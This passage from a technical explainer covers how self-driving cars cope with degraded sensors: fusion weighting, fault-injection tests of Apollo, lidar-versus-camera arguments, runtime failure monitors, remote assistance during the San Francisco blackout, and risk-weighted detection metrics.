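V_damaged = V_clean × e^(αM)

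With α = 3, the target uncertainty for a half-damaged cell is 4.5 times its clean value, and for a destroyed cell 20 times. When the car drives, the network multiplies the data in each cell by

t × e^(−ηV)

where *η* is a learned positive number and *t* expresses trust in the sensor as a whole. A muddy patch then counts for little, while the clear part of the same image keeps most of its weight.

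Tao and colleagues tested the method in a simulator on 36 routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction. TransFuser, the best of the other designs they tested, also combines cameras and lidar but does not estimate damage.

| Damaged sensor | TransFuser | Cell-by-cell weighting |
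|---|---|---|
| Camera | 32.1 | 42.6 |
| Lidar | 36.4 | 44.9 |
| Both | 24.5 | 38.2 |

The improvement appears in all three rows, but each score is an average of three runs that typically varied by five to seven points, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. The driving was still poor. With a damaged camera, the new system completed 91% of the route distance on average but lost about half its score to infractions. The system was fast enough, taking 34 milliseconds per frame on a workstation graphics card.

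This driving test used the same set of faults as training, although on new routes and sometimes at greater severity. Colour shifts raised the estimated uncertainty by only 10%, and when a sensor lost its signal entirely, the network could no longer identify which cells were reliable. When both sensors deteriorated together, the network sharply reduced the lidar's weight and increased the damaged camera's. The weights compare the two sensors on scales that do not quite match. Because they are relative, they also cannot indicate when all the sensors are failing and the car should slow down.

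### When fusion itself fails

Sensor fusion can also produce errors from correct data. In *Detecting Multi-Sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*, Zhong, Hu and colleagues (2022) tested two widely used fusion methods in simulation and traced more than 150 errors to the fusion method.

In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Tian, Ding and colleagues tested Apollo, the automated driving system of the Chinese company Baidu, by running each simulated scenario with and without a sensor fault. They counted a violation only if Apollo drove safely in the same scenario without the fault. Violations included collisions, running red lights, blocking other traffic and failing to reach the destination.

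| Fault | Scenarios with a violation, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Mist on the camera lens | 0.2 |
| Camera knocked out of line | 0.6 |
| Blurred camera image | 25.0 |
| Overexposed camera image | 28.1 |
| Broken camera lens | 34.2 |
| Strong light on the lidar | 65.7 |
| Lidar knocked out of line | 95.0 |

These figures are averages over ten repetitions. They are not estimates of how often such faults cause trouble on the road, because a search program looked for the most harmful version of the fault in every scenario. Apollo coped with a misaligned camera because the lidar supplied the correct positions. A working camera hardly ever compensated for a misaligned lidar, since the software relied on lidar for distance.

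Tian and colleagues then tried to reproduce some of the violations with a real car and cardboard boxes as obstacles. They succeeded in about 60% of the cases with camera faults and 80% of those with a misaligned or displaced lidar. When they shone a bright light at both sensors, they reproduced 92%.

### Why shared causes matter

The bright light defeats the usual argument for redundancy. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of pedestrians, and the car reacts if either one detects somebody. The chance that both miss is

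P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(lidar misses, given that the camera has missed)

If the misses are independent, the second factor is also 1%, so the product is 0.01%, or one pedestrian in 10,000. This is a hundredth of the miss rate with one sensor.

Now suppose half of each sensor's misses have a shared cause, such as dense fog, that makes both fail together. This happens for 0.5% of pedestrians. The remaining misses are independent, and they coincide in about 0.5% × 0.5% = 0.0025% of cases. The joint miss rate is then about 0.5%, fifty times the independent figure, and the second sensor has only halved the risk. The same calculation for other shares gives:

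| Share of each sensor's misses with a common cause | Both sensors miss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 0.50% |

Even a 1% share doubles the joint miss rate. A third sensor would help with the shared part only if it worked in conditions where the other two fail, as radar often does in fog.

Detectors can fail together because of a gap in their training data as well as for physical reasons. If neither the camera network nor the lidar network was trained on wheelchair users, both may miss the same person on a clear day. Measuring each detector's miss rate separately will not reveal this. Engineers have to count how often both detectors miss the same person, and joint misses can be so rare that measuring them takes a very large amount of labelled data.

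### Cameras alone, or cameras with lidar

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that adding lidar or radar to cameras makes a car less safe because the software has to decide which sensor to believe when they disagree. Disagreements would be common. Two independent sensors that each miss 1% of pedestrians would disagree about roughly one pedestrian in fifty. If the software accepted only detections on which both sensors agreed, it would miss about 2% of pedestrians, twice as many as with a single sensor. If it accepted a detection from either sensor, it would miss almost no pedestrians but would brake for the false alarms of both.

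The results for Apollo give this argument some support, since a car without lidar can't be affected by a misaligned one. But they count only against a particular way of combining sensors. Tao and colleagues showed in simulation that fusion software can give a damaged sensor less weight. Disagreement between sensors is also useful, because it shows that at least one of them is wrong. A car with only one kind of sensor gets no such warning when that sensor misses a person.

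Tesla also argues that its scale helps with training, because its millions of customer cars have cameras and can collect rare scenes that a robotaxi company would seldom encounter. Suppose one kind of scene occurs once per billion miles. Waymo, driving four million miles a week, would wait almost five years for an example, while a fleet of five million cars each driving 1,000 miles a month would encounter five a month. The cars' software still has to identify which scenes are worth sending back, which is difficult when it misinterprets them.

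The main argument for adding lidar is that lidar and cameras fail in different conditions. Darkness and low sun do not degrade lidar the way they degrade a camera. More training can teach a network to make better use of a dim image, or to slow down when it can't see, but it cannot recover a pedestrian hidden from the camera by glare. The US investigation of Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility is therefore relevant to the dispute over lidar. Cost used to be a strong argument against lidar. Early roof-mounted units cost tens of thousands of dollars, but suppliers now sell models for ordinary cars for hundreds.

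Public benchmarks favour having both sensors. In tests reported in *RESBev* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the camera-only network BEVFormer scored 51.8 for detection on clean data, while BEVFusion, which uses both sensors, scored 70.9. Across five kinds of damage to the data, BEVFusion averaged 51.1, about the same as BEVFormer's score on clean data. But the two networks differ in more than their sensors, and the dataset has only 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, so the result is weak evidence against Tesla's argument about scale. A fair test would train both kinds of system on the same very large fleet's data, and neither company has published one. For now, the argument that different sensors fail in different ways has more evidence behind it, especially for cars with no driver to take over in glare.

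### Rebuilding the scene from the previous frame

A car without lidar can still use camera frames from a moment earlier. Most vehicles in one frame also appear in the next, in positions that the software can roughly predict. Zhuo and colleagues built RESBev, which uses this predictability to repair the network's internal map of the scene before the detection stage processes it.

The system predicts the current map from the previous frame's map and the car's own movement. It then compares this prediction with the map from the current, possibly damaged images, and adds the information that seems reliable. A learned factor between 0 and 1 controls how much it adds. The researchers train the system by damaging the current images and having it reproduce the map that clean images would have given.

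In a preliminary experiment with noisy images, repairing the overhead map gave a score of 31.6, compared with 16.4 for repairing the features of the separate camera images and 18.7 for repairing the final output. The camera features shift whenever the car moves, and the final output has already lost most of the detail. Predicting the current map also worked better than the more common approach of blending old and new maps, which carries the damage into the result.

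Zhuo and colleagues trained RESBev on fog, excessive brightness, lost frames and two kinds of attack. They tested it on five kinds of damage that were not in its training data: snow, darkness, noise, failed cameras and another attack. The scores below measure how well the predicted vehicle areas overlap with the real ones, where 100 is a perfect match.

| Camera-only network | Clean images | Unfamiliar damage | Unfamiliar damage, with RESBev |
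|---|---|---|---|
| LSS | 33.0 | 9.2 | 28.8 |
| GaussianLSS | 42.8 | 14.0 | 31.7 |
| BEVFormer | 46.7 | 24.6 | 39.5 |
| SimpleBEV | 55.7 | 16.0 | 33.1 |

The gains on held-out kinds of damage were about as large as on the kinds used in training, which is better evidence of general improvement than most augmentation studies provide. However, the held-out kinds resemble the others, since snow whitens an image much as fog does and all three attacks make small changes to pixels. Recovery is also incomplete. SimpleBEV has the best score on clean images, but even with RESBev it reaches only about 60% of that score on damaged ones.

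The results suggest that RESBev relies heavily on predictions from memory. With SimpleBEV, it scored 33.7 when one of the six cameras had failed and 33.8 when four had. Four failed cameras hide most of the surroundings, so the second score must come largely from the prediction. In another test, the prediction alone scored 30.1, and adding the current images raised the score only to 32.8.

Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that the prediction cannot include a car that suddenly drives into the scene, and they rely on the current images to reveal it. An average score would barely fall if the system missed such cars. For example, if 19 of 20 vehicles were already in view, the system could miss every new arrival and still detect 95% of the vehicles. The woman stepping off the kerb is also a new arrival, and a useful further test would score only the objects that appeared after the damage began.

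RESBev also adds about 46 milliseconds of processing per frame, which slowed BEVFormer from 2.7 to 2.4 frames a second on the researchers' hardware. This delay is small, but BEVFormer was already much too slow for a car. Even without RESBev, a car travelling at 50 km/h would cover about five metres between frames.

### What a certificate can guarantee

The methods described so far have only passed tests, and a later attack or an unusual snowfall may still defeat them. A certified bound is a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the output. The simple stop-sign classifier has one because changing each input number by at most ε cannot cancel a total above ε·w·n.

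Software can calculate how much each layer's output in a deep network could change, given the range of possible changes in the previous layer's output. These ranges usually widen from layer to layer until they are too broad to prove anything. Some researchers therefore train networks to keep the ranges narrow. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* describes a method that combines proofs based on these ranges with adversarial training.

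Randomised smoothing scales to larger networks. The software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise of standard deviation *σ* to each and takes the label that the network gives most often. If the true share of noisy copies that receive this label is at least *p*, no change smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel differences.

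With brightness running from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58. A colour image 100 pixels square contains 30,000 numbers, and changing each by 0.0034 produces a total change of that size. This is less than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. In a full high-definition frame, which contains about 6.2 million numbers, changing each by a seventeenth of a step is enough. Fog that removes 70% of a pedestrian's contrast is far outside any such bound.

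The method requires a lot of computation as well. Even if every copy receives the same label, it takes about 300 copies to establish with 95% confidence that *p* is at least 0.99, by the rule of three. At ten frames a second, each camera would require 3,000 passes through the network every second. The proof also covers only a single label for a single image, whereas a car has to locate an unknown number of objects and follow them over time.

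Even a much larger bound would guarantee only that the output stays the same, not that it is correct, so a network that labelled every image "empty road" would satisfy a bound of any size.

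## Detecting perception failure while driving

Better training reduces the number of people a car fails to detect, but never to zero. A miss does less harm if the car detects that its perception has become unreliable and slows down in time. Such failures are hard to detect because the detector outputs the same list of objects for an empty road as for one with an undetected pedestrian on it, so any warning has to come from other evidence.

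### What a confidence score is worth

The cheapest evidence is the detector's own confidence. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) calls a detector calibrated when its scores match how often it is right, so that about 80% of boxes with a score of 0.8 are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. Engineers sort *N* boxes into bins by score, compare each bin's average score with the share of its boxes that are correct, and average the gaps:

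ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |share correct_m − average score_m|

where *n_m* is the number of boxes in bin *m*. An invented case with 100 boxes shows how it works:

| Average score in bin | Boxes | Correct in clear weather | Correct in fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 44 (88%) | 35 (70%) |
| 0.7 | 30 | 21 (70%) | 15 (50%) |
| 0.3 | 20 | 6 (30%) | 4 (20%) |

In clear weather only the top bin is miscalibrated, and the ECE is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. In fog the ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.18, so the scores are 18 percentage points too high on average.

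Mahin and colleagues used this measure to compare their five detectors in changing weather. The YOLO detectors' scores matched their actual accuracy most closely.

A detector can have a low ECE and still be unsafe. ECE covers only the boxes that the detector reports, so a pedestrian it misses does not affect the result. In the clear-weather example, 71 of the 100 boxes are correct. A detector that gave every box a score of 0.71 would have a perfect ECE of zero, even though its scores could not distinguish correct boxes from incorrect ones.

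Engineers can correct the scores after training by fitting an adjustment on labelled images. But *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) points out that adjustments fitted on familiar data fail in unfamiliar conditions such as heavy rain or snow. It proposes an adjustment that also depends on how densely the training data cover inputs like the current one.

Calibration matters because it lets engineers choose a sensible threshold. Suppose they would accept *λ* false alarms to avoid one miss. If a box has a probability *p* of being a real object, dropping it has an expected cost of λp and keeping it costs 1 − p. The car should therefore keep the box whenever

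p ≥ 1/(1 + λ)

With λ = 9, the rule keeps every box with at least a 10% chance of being real. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* proposes it because fixed thresholds work poorly when conditions change. In its tests, a threshold was chosen on clear days so that the detector missed at most 20% of objects, but at night the detector missed 28% to 36% with the same threshold. Lower thresholds brought the misses back to 20% but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. At that point the detector has little useful information left, and changing the threshold cannot add any.

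### Confident and wrong

A detector can be very confident about something unlike anything in its training data. The simple stop-sign classifier described earlier adds up weighted numbers to get a total *z*. A standard way to turn this into a score is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

A total of 3 gives a score of 0.95, and a total of 6 gives 0.998. The score depends on the input's distance from the boundary between "stop sign" and "not a stop sign", not on its distance from the training images. If ordinary stop signs have totals of about 3, a strange red object with a total of 6 gets a higher score than any of them.

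Many networks also have to divide 100% of their confidence among a fixed list of classes. If the only classes are cars, trucks and pedestrians, the network cannot classify an electric scooter as none of these. Koopman considers this overconfidence a huge technical challenge that is far from solved.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately for the same task, often on the same data but from different random starting values. Training pushes the networks towards the same answers on familiar inputs, so they should agree there, but it does not force them to agree on unfamiliar ones. Scores of 0.95, 0.93, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.95 for a pedestrian suggest a familiar input. Scores of 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8 have an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.26, and this wide spread suggests an unfamiliar one.

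Five networks need about five times the computation of one, and all five can still miss the same object. In NIST's faster drive towards a partly hidden stop sign, all five detectors missed the sign until too late, so comparing their outputs would not have raised an alarm. Ensembles can also agree too closely on where an object is. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* cites a 2024 test on everyday photographs in which the position ranges derived from an ensemble contained the true bounding box 21% of the time, against a target of 90%.

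### Detecting unfamiliar scenes

An out-of-distribution detector estimates directly how unusual an input is. One simple method records the network's activations (the numbers its middle layers produce) for many ordinary training scenes. On the road, software measures how far the current activations are from the nearest recorded ones and raises an alarm if the distance is large.

Other methods mark the unfamiliar parts of an image. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) trains on street scenes with objects pasted in from other photographs, and tests on images of animals, odd vehicles and debris on the road. Researchers usually report the share of ordinary pixels that such a method wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

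Unfamiliar objects are not necessarily dangerous, however. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) found that two earlier methods flagged tree trunks in forests as unknown objects. Its own method avoided this mistake and detected armchairs, fallen branches and yoga mats. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar objects would give no warning when the car missed an ordinary pedestrian on an ordinary street.

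Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, therefore trained a monitor to predict misses themselves. It reads summary statistics of the activations inside a lidar detector over four frames, covering a second and a half. An error frame is one in which the detector misses at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car. The test set had 918 error frames and 5,101 good ones. The published rates for the best version work out as follows:

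| Error frames caught | Good frames flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 459 (50%) | 1,219 (24%) | 27% |
| 734 (80%) | 2,561 (50%) | 22% |
| 826 (90%) | 3,275 (64%) | 20% |
| 872 (95%) | 3,872 (76%) | 18% |

Alarms at random moments would be correct 15% of the time, because 15% of the frames in the test set are error frames. The monitor does better than chance, but a car that slowed at every alarm in the bottom row would be slowing most of the time. Yatbaz and colleagues present it as an extra signal that takes little compute, not as a standalone safeguard.

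Given one error frame and one good frame, the new monitor ranked the error frame as more suspicious 70% of the time. Ranking the frames by low detector confidence picked the error frame only 44% of the time, which is worse than chance. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that this is because crowded scenes contain both more objects to miss and more objects that the detector finds with high confidence.

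They also tested whether the monitor could give advance warning. A version of it ranked frames correctly 70% of the time for errors half a second ahead and 67% for errors 2.5 seconds ahead. At 50 km/h a car covers 35 metres in 2.5 seconds, which is enough distance to stop. But some of this accuracy may come from detecting errors that had already begun, because a detector that misses a person often still misses them two seconds later.

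### Checks over time and between sensors

People do not suddenly disappear, so a car can check for missed detections by comparing its current list of objects with the list from a moment ago. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, turned this idea into a rule. While a pedestrian is within 30 metres in front of the car, the detector must report the person with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. A small program checks the rule continuously, using less than 0.1% of the detector's processor time.

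In one simulated drive, the car turned a corner into low sun, and glare saturated the camera for about 1.5 seconds. The detector lost a pedestrian for 12 consecutive frames. This broke the rule that a person close to the car should not disappear from the detections without leaving the area, so the monitor raised an alarm. The detector broke this rule in 31 of 100 difficult scenarios, and the monitor detected 29 of the 31. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios.

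Yang and Wang define failure differently from Yatbaz and colleagues, so their seemingly far better results are not directly comparable. They counted a failure when the detector broke the same rule that the monitor checks, which makes a high detection rate almost guaranteed. In the two failures that the monitor missed, the detector had labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. The rule also depends on an earlier detection, so the monitor cannot catch the failure if the detector has never detected the woman at the kerb.

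Checks over time involve a trade-off between speed and false alarms. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) watches the errors in the car's predictions of how other road users will move, and treats a shift in those errors as a sign of an unfamiliar situation. In the standard version of this method, software keeps a running total:

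W_new = max(0, W_old + log[g(e)/f(e)])

Here *e* is the latest prediction error, *f(e)* is how probable such an error is in familiar situations and *g(e)* how probable it is in unfamiliar ones. The alarm sounds when *W* passes a threshold *h*. If the frames are independent, false alarms are at least e^h frames apart on average. Suppose that an unfamiliar scene adds 0.5 per frame and the car processes ten frames a second:

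| Threshold *h* | Typical delay | Distance at 50 km/h | Average time between false alarms, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 second | 14 m | 15 seconds |
| 10 | 2 seconds | 28 m | 37 minutes |
| 15 | 3 seconds | 42 m | 91 hours |

Each extra second of waiting makes false alarms about 150 times rarer. Waiting is well worthwhile for fog that thickens over several minutes, but it does not help with a pedestrian two seconds away. Actual performance would be worse, because real frames are not independent and engineers rarely know *g*.

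Comparing sensors can reveal a failure immediately, for example when the lidar returns a person-sized cluster of points where the camera network detects nothing. But it can't reveal a failure when both sensors miss the same person, and ordinary disagreements between sensors are common enough to cause many alarms.

### Blocked and dazzled sensors

Degradation detection checks the sensor data for signs of a problem, rather than the list of detected objects. Glare raises large areas of an image to maximum brightness. Blur and fog remove fine detail and contrast. Dirt on a lens leaves a patch that stays still while the rest of the picture moves, so software can find it by comparing frames as the car drives. A lidar in fog returns fewer distant points and more false ones close to the car. If the car has a detailed map, it can also check whether it still detects buildings and signs at their usual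 range.

Software must then estimate from these signs how far away the car can detect objects, because that distance determines how fast it can safely go. The NIST study's stopping-distance formula can be used to calculate the limit. Assuming a one-second reaction time and dry asphalt, a car that can detect a pedestrian 30 metres away must drive no faster than about 53 km/h. If glare cuts the distance to 15 metres, the limit falls to 33 km/h.

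Measuring degradation is harder than listing its signs. Aher trained a network to estimate sensor health from video, with only weak results, and the camera-based weather estimators in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* could not reliably distinguish fog from other conditions. A dark, featureless image may also come from a clean camera on an unlit country road. If the detection function reacts too late, the car or its driver has no time to respond, which is a central issue in the US investigation of Tesla's driver assistance.

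### Why most alarms are false

Imagine an excellent monitor that catches 99% of unsafe scenes and raises a false alarm in only 1% of safe ones. Suppose that one scene in 10,000 is truly unsafe. Out of a million scenes, 100 are unsafe and the monitor catches 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 safe scenes, or 9,999. The chance that a given alarm is correct is

99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

Only about one in 100 of the monitor's alerts is correct, because safe scenes are far more common than unsafe ones. If each scene lasts ten seconds, the car encounters an unsafe scene every 28 hours of driving, and the monitor raises a false alarm every 17 minutes.

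For half of its alarms to be correct, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 10,000. A hundred test scenarios are too few to establish a rate that low. Yang and Wang recorded no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, but they calculate that the true rate could still be as high as 3.6%. Engineers could instead require two monitors to agree before raising an alarm. If both were as accurate as the one above and their errors were independent, together they would catch 98% of unsafe scenes with a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000. However, monitors that use the same camera are unlikely to make independent errors.

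A monitor can be useful even if most of its alarms are false, as long as the vehicle responds mildly. Easing off the accelerator every 17 minutes delays the vehicle by a few seconds, but braking hard that often would cause rear-end crashes.

### What the car can do with a warning

Slowing down is the natural response to a weak warning, because it lets the sensors capture more frames over the same distance and shortens the stopping distance. If the warning is stronger, the car can stop, preferably out of traffic. Engineers call this stopped state a minimal risk condition. Some risk remains, because a car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind, and one that stops in a narrow street may block an ambulance.

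A car with a driver can hand over control, but a driver who has been reading needs several seconds to look up and understand what is happening on the road. Handing over therefore suits slow changes, such as approaching fog, much better than a sudden failure to detect an object.

A basic backup controller can also take over when a simple checker, of the kind Koopman proposed, finds that the main system has broken a fixed rule. A checker could read lidar points directly and brake for any solid cluster in the car's path. Because it would not depend on the main network's list of objects, it could protect a pedestrian whom that network failed to classify, but it would also brake for some harmless things, such as a cloud of steam.

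*Dual Stress* (2026) tested how often braking in response to an alarm prevents a collision. Its alarm comes from a monitor that checks the planning software rather than perception. The study reran 85 simulated scenarios that had ended in a collision, this time with full braking from the moment of the alarm, and the car avoided the collision in 82. The study had not yet tested the same braking at moments when no alarm had sounded, so part of the benefit may come simply from braking early.

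Detecting a problem does not guarantee that the backup controller can handle it. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that most of its remaining failures happened after the backup controller had taken over, because it could not always recover in dense traffic.

### Asking a person

Robotaxis have one more option. Remote assistance means that a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle information or advice. Koopman argues that it is essential to the safety of current robotaxis, and that it works only if four conditions hold:

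- The car has to know when to ask. If it is confidently wrong, nobody gets a request.
- The assistant needs an adequate picture of the situation, which may include earlier events, such as a "road closed" sign that the car passed a quarter of a mile back.
- The assistant needs enough time and enough control over the car to solve the problem. Understanding a complex scene may take tens of seconds.
- Assistants must rarely make dangerous mistakes, because the car often cannot catch them.

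Operators describe a more modest role for remote assistants. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control*, assistants do not drive the cars or monitor them continuously. They answer specific questions, and the driving software can reject their answers. About 70 were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. A signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an American centre, and 250 milliseconds for a centre abroad. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that some American staff could make a stopped car creep forward at 2 mph, but had done so only in training.

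Companies differ in how they use remote staff. Tesla told US Senator Edward J. Markey that its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. All seven companies Markey questioned said their cars would ignore dangerous advice, and none would disclose how often remote staff help.

Koopman's condition that a car must detect when it needs help is more important given Waymo's account. If nobody watches the cars continuously, remote assistance can help when the software flags uncertainty, but not when it fails to detect a pedestrian and has no sign that anything is wrong.

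An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 tested the claim that cars can reject bad advice. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US crash investigators, describes an empty Waymo car that stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. It sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to an assistant in Michigan, who answered "No". The car had stopped correctly and requested help at the right time, in daylight and clear weather, but the wrong answer led it to pass the bus illegally. Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. The option of rejecting advice did not help, presumably because the question was about the same fact that the car's own system was uncertain about.

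### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a power failure darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send an assistant a request to confirm that they may go, and wait for the answer. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They had no notable trouble for the first hours, but at about 5 pm requests rose far above the usual level and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

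The regulator counts every stop of two minutes or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo recorded 1,593 of these in the area, though not all were at dark signals. In more than 96% of them, the car then drove on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that people had to retrieve cars 62 times, and that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold on the company's hotline for first responders. A state law now requires operators to answer such calls within 30 seconds.

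Such a service can cope for hours and then fail quickly. Suppose 70 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. At 120 requests a minute, hardly anyone waits. At 160, the queue grows by 20 a minute, and after 15 minutes a new request has 300 ahead of it and waits more than two minutes. False alarms use the same capacity. The monitor in the base-rate example, running in 3,000 cars, would generate 180 requests a minute on an ordinary day.

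Both sides can find support in the blackout. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully, and explains the requests for confirmation as a precaution from early deployment. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". In Koopman's terms, the cars requested help when they needed it, but the assistants lacked the time to reply. However, the blackout undermines the description of remote assistance as mere advice, because a car that will not move until somebody answers depends on the answer, even if it can reject it.

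Blackouts are difficult for such a system because every car runs the same software, so the same uncertainty arises in all of them at once. In *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Koopman notes that if 98% of 1,000 robotaxis handle an event correctly, 20 are still stuck, possibly at 20 different junctions.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes its product director as saying that cars in such a region no longer need to send requests about dark signals. This should prevent the same queue, but it removes a human check at those junctions, so safety there depends more on the car's own perception. It does not prevent surges with other causes. DiFeliciantonio's *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries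 to Washington* (2026) reports that traffic jams on 4 July 2026 brought the cars under renewed scrutiny.

An earthquake could also cut the connection to the assistants. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the December outage knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights. Several companies told Markey's office that a car that loses contact will typically pull over, which assumes it can find a safe place without help. Koopman has proposed a full-scale rehearsal in San Francisco to find out which of these assumptions fail. US airports must hold a similar emergency exercise every three years.

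## From perception errors to crash risk in simulation

A detection error causes harm only if it affects how the car drives. Missing a parked van across the street usually changes nothing, but missing a cyclist in the lane ahead for one second can be fatal. A detection rate gives both errors equal weight. Researchers have therefore tried weighting errors by how dangerous they are, and simulating a car that drives with the errors to see whether it crashes.

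### Twelve chances to detect a pedestrian

Take a car that travels at 50 km/h (13.9 metres a second), needs 0.5 seconds to respond to a detection and then brakes at 6 m/s². Its stopping distance is

v·t + v²/(2a) = 13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9²/(2 × 6) ≈ 23 metres

If a pedestrian in the car's path first becomes visible at 40 metres, the car can travel 17 metres before it is too late to stop. That takes about 1.2 seconds, or 12 frames at ten frames a second.

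Suppose the detection rate is 90%. If errors are independent from frame to frame, the chance that the detector misses the pedestrian in all 12 frames is 0.1¹², or one in a trillion. Now suppose the detector never detects 1% of pedestrians, perhaps because of their clothing or posture, and detects the others in 90.9% of frames. Its average detection rate is still 90%, but the chance of missing a pedestrian 12 times in a row is now one in a hundred, ten billion times higher. Real misses can persist like this, as they did for the partly hidden stop sign in the road test by Vassilev and colleagues.

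A late detection still reduces the impact speed. The car in the example would hit the pedestrian at about 22 km/h if it detected her at 20 metres, and at about 45 km/h if it detected her at 10 metres. A detection rate does not reflect that difference either.

Averaging over distance causes a similar problem. *Zenseact Open Dataset* (2023) reports that one detector had an average precision of 0.25 on objects up to 150 metres away, but 0.33 within 50 metres and 0.06 between 100 and 150 metres. The short-range figure matters most at 50 km/h, but at 130 km/h the example car would need about 127 metres to stop, so its safety would depend on the range where the detector found very little.

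### Safety zones from reachability analysis

Many detection errors involve objects that could not collide with the car whatever anybody did. Reachability analysis, a branch of control theory, can identify them by calculating which situations can develop from a given starting point. Topan, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-Dynamics-Aware Perception Zones for Obstacle Detection Safety Evaluation*, a study from the chipmaker NVIDIA, used it to define a safety zone:

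S = {z : some choice of steering and acceleration by both vehicles leads from z to a collision within time T}

Here *z* describes the other vehicle's relative position and heading and the speeds of both vehicles. Software works backwards from collisions to find every *z* that could lead to one. This computation took about four minutes on a grid of 7.2 million points, and checking an object against the stored result took 4.5 milliseconds.

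The zone has to be complete, meaning it contains every object that could be involved in a collision. Topan and colleagues achieve this by assuming that both vehicles may steer towards each other. They accept that the zone will also contain some harmless objects, because that only makes the test stricter. But completeness depends on the assumed limits, such as a maximum acceleration of 4.5 m/s² for the other vehicle.

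They applied the method to false alarms. A falsely detected vehicle counted as safety-critical if the car could still reach the vehicle's supposed position while braking at 3.5 m/s² after a half-second delay. In that case the car might brake harder and risk being hit from behind. Of 4,644 false detections by an off-the-shelf detector, only 35 were safety-critical. A circle with a radius based on the car's stopping distance contained 305 false detections but missed 13 of those 35, because it ignores the other vehicle's heading and speed.

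If the assumptions are right, more than 99% of the false alarms could not have caused dangerous braking. Topan and colleagues did not test this by having a car drive with the false alarms present. They also judged each frame separately, although a false alarm that lasts one frame may have no effect on the car. The same mathematics could cover missed objects, but these results do not include them.

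### EPSM and the most dangerous miss

Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, do score missed objects. Their metric, published in December 2025, gives each object a criticality *C* and a severity *I*, both between 0 and 1. For a vehicle on a collision course, criticality depends on the time to collision (TTC) in seconds:

C = 1/(1 + e^(3·(TTC − 2.5)))

When the example car is travelling at 50 km/h, a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead is 2.9 seconds away and has a criticality of 0.24. The criticality rises to 0.93 at 23 metres, the last point at which the car could stop in time. Other terms cover near misses and vehicles approaching from behind. A pedestrian within five or six metres always gets the maximum criticality, since pedestrians can change direction abruptly. Severity comes from statistical models of real accidents, which for pedestrians use the car's speed and the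 pedestrian's age.

The object score is

S = 1 − (16w₁ + 4w₂ + w₃ + …)/(16c₁ + 4c₂ + c₃ + …)

where *w* is C × I for a missed object, *c* is the criticality alone, and the most dangerous miss comes first. Suppose a detector finds five harmless objects with a criticality of 0.1 each but misses one with a criticality of 0.9 and a severity of 0.8. It has detected 83% of the objects, but its safety score is only 0.24. EPSM combines this with a score for lane detection, using a formula that stays close to the worse of the two. It then adjusts the result according to whether a missed object is in the detected lane.

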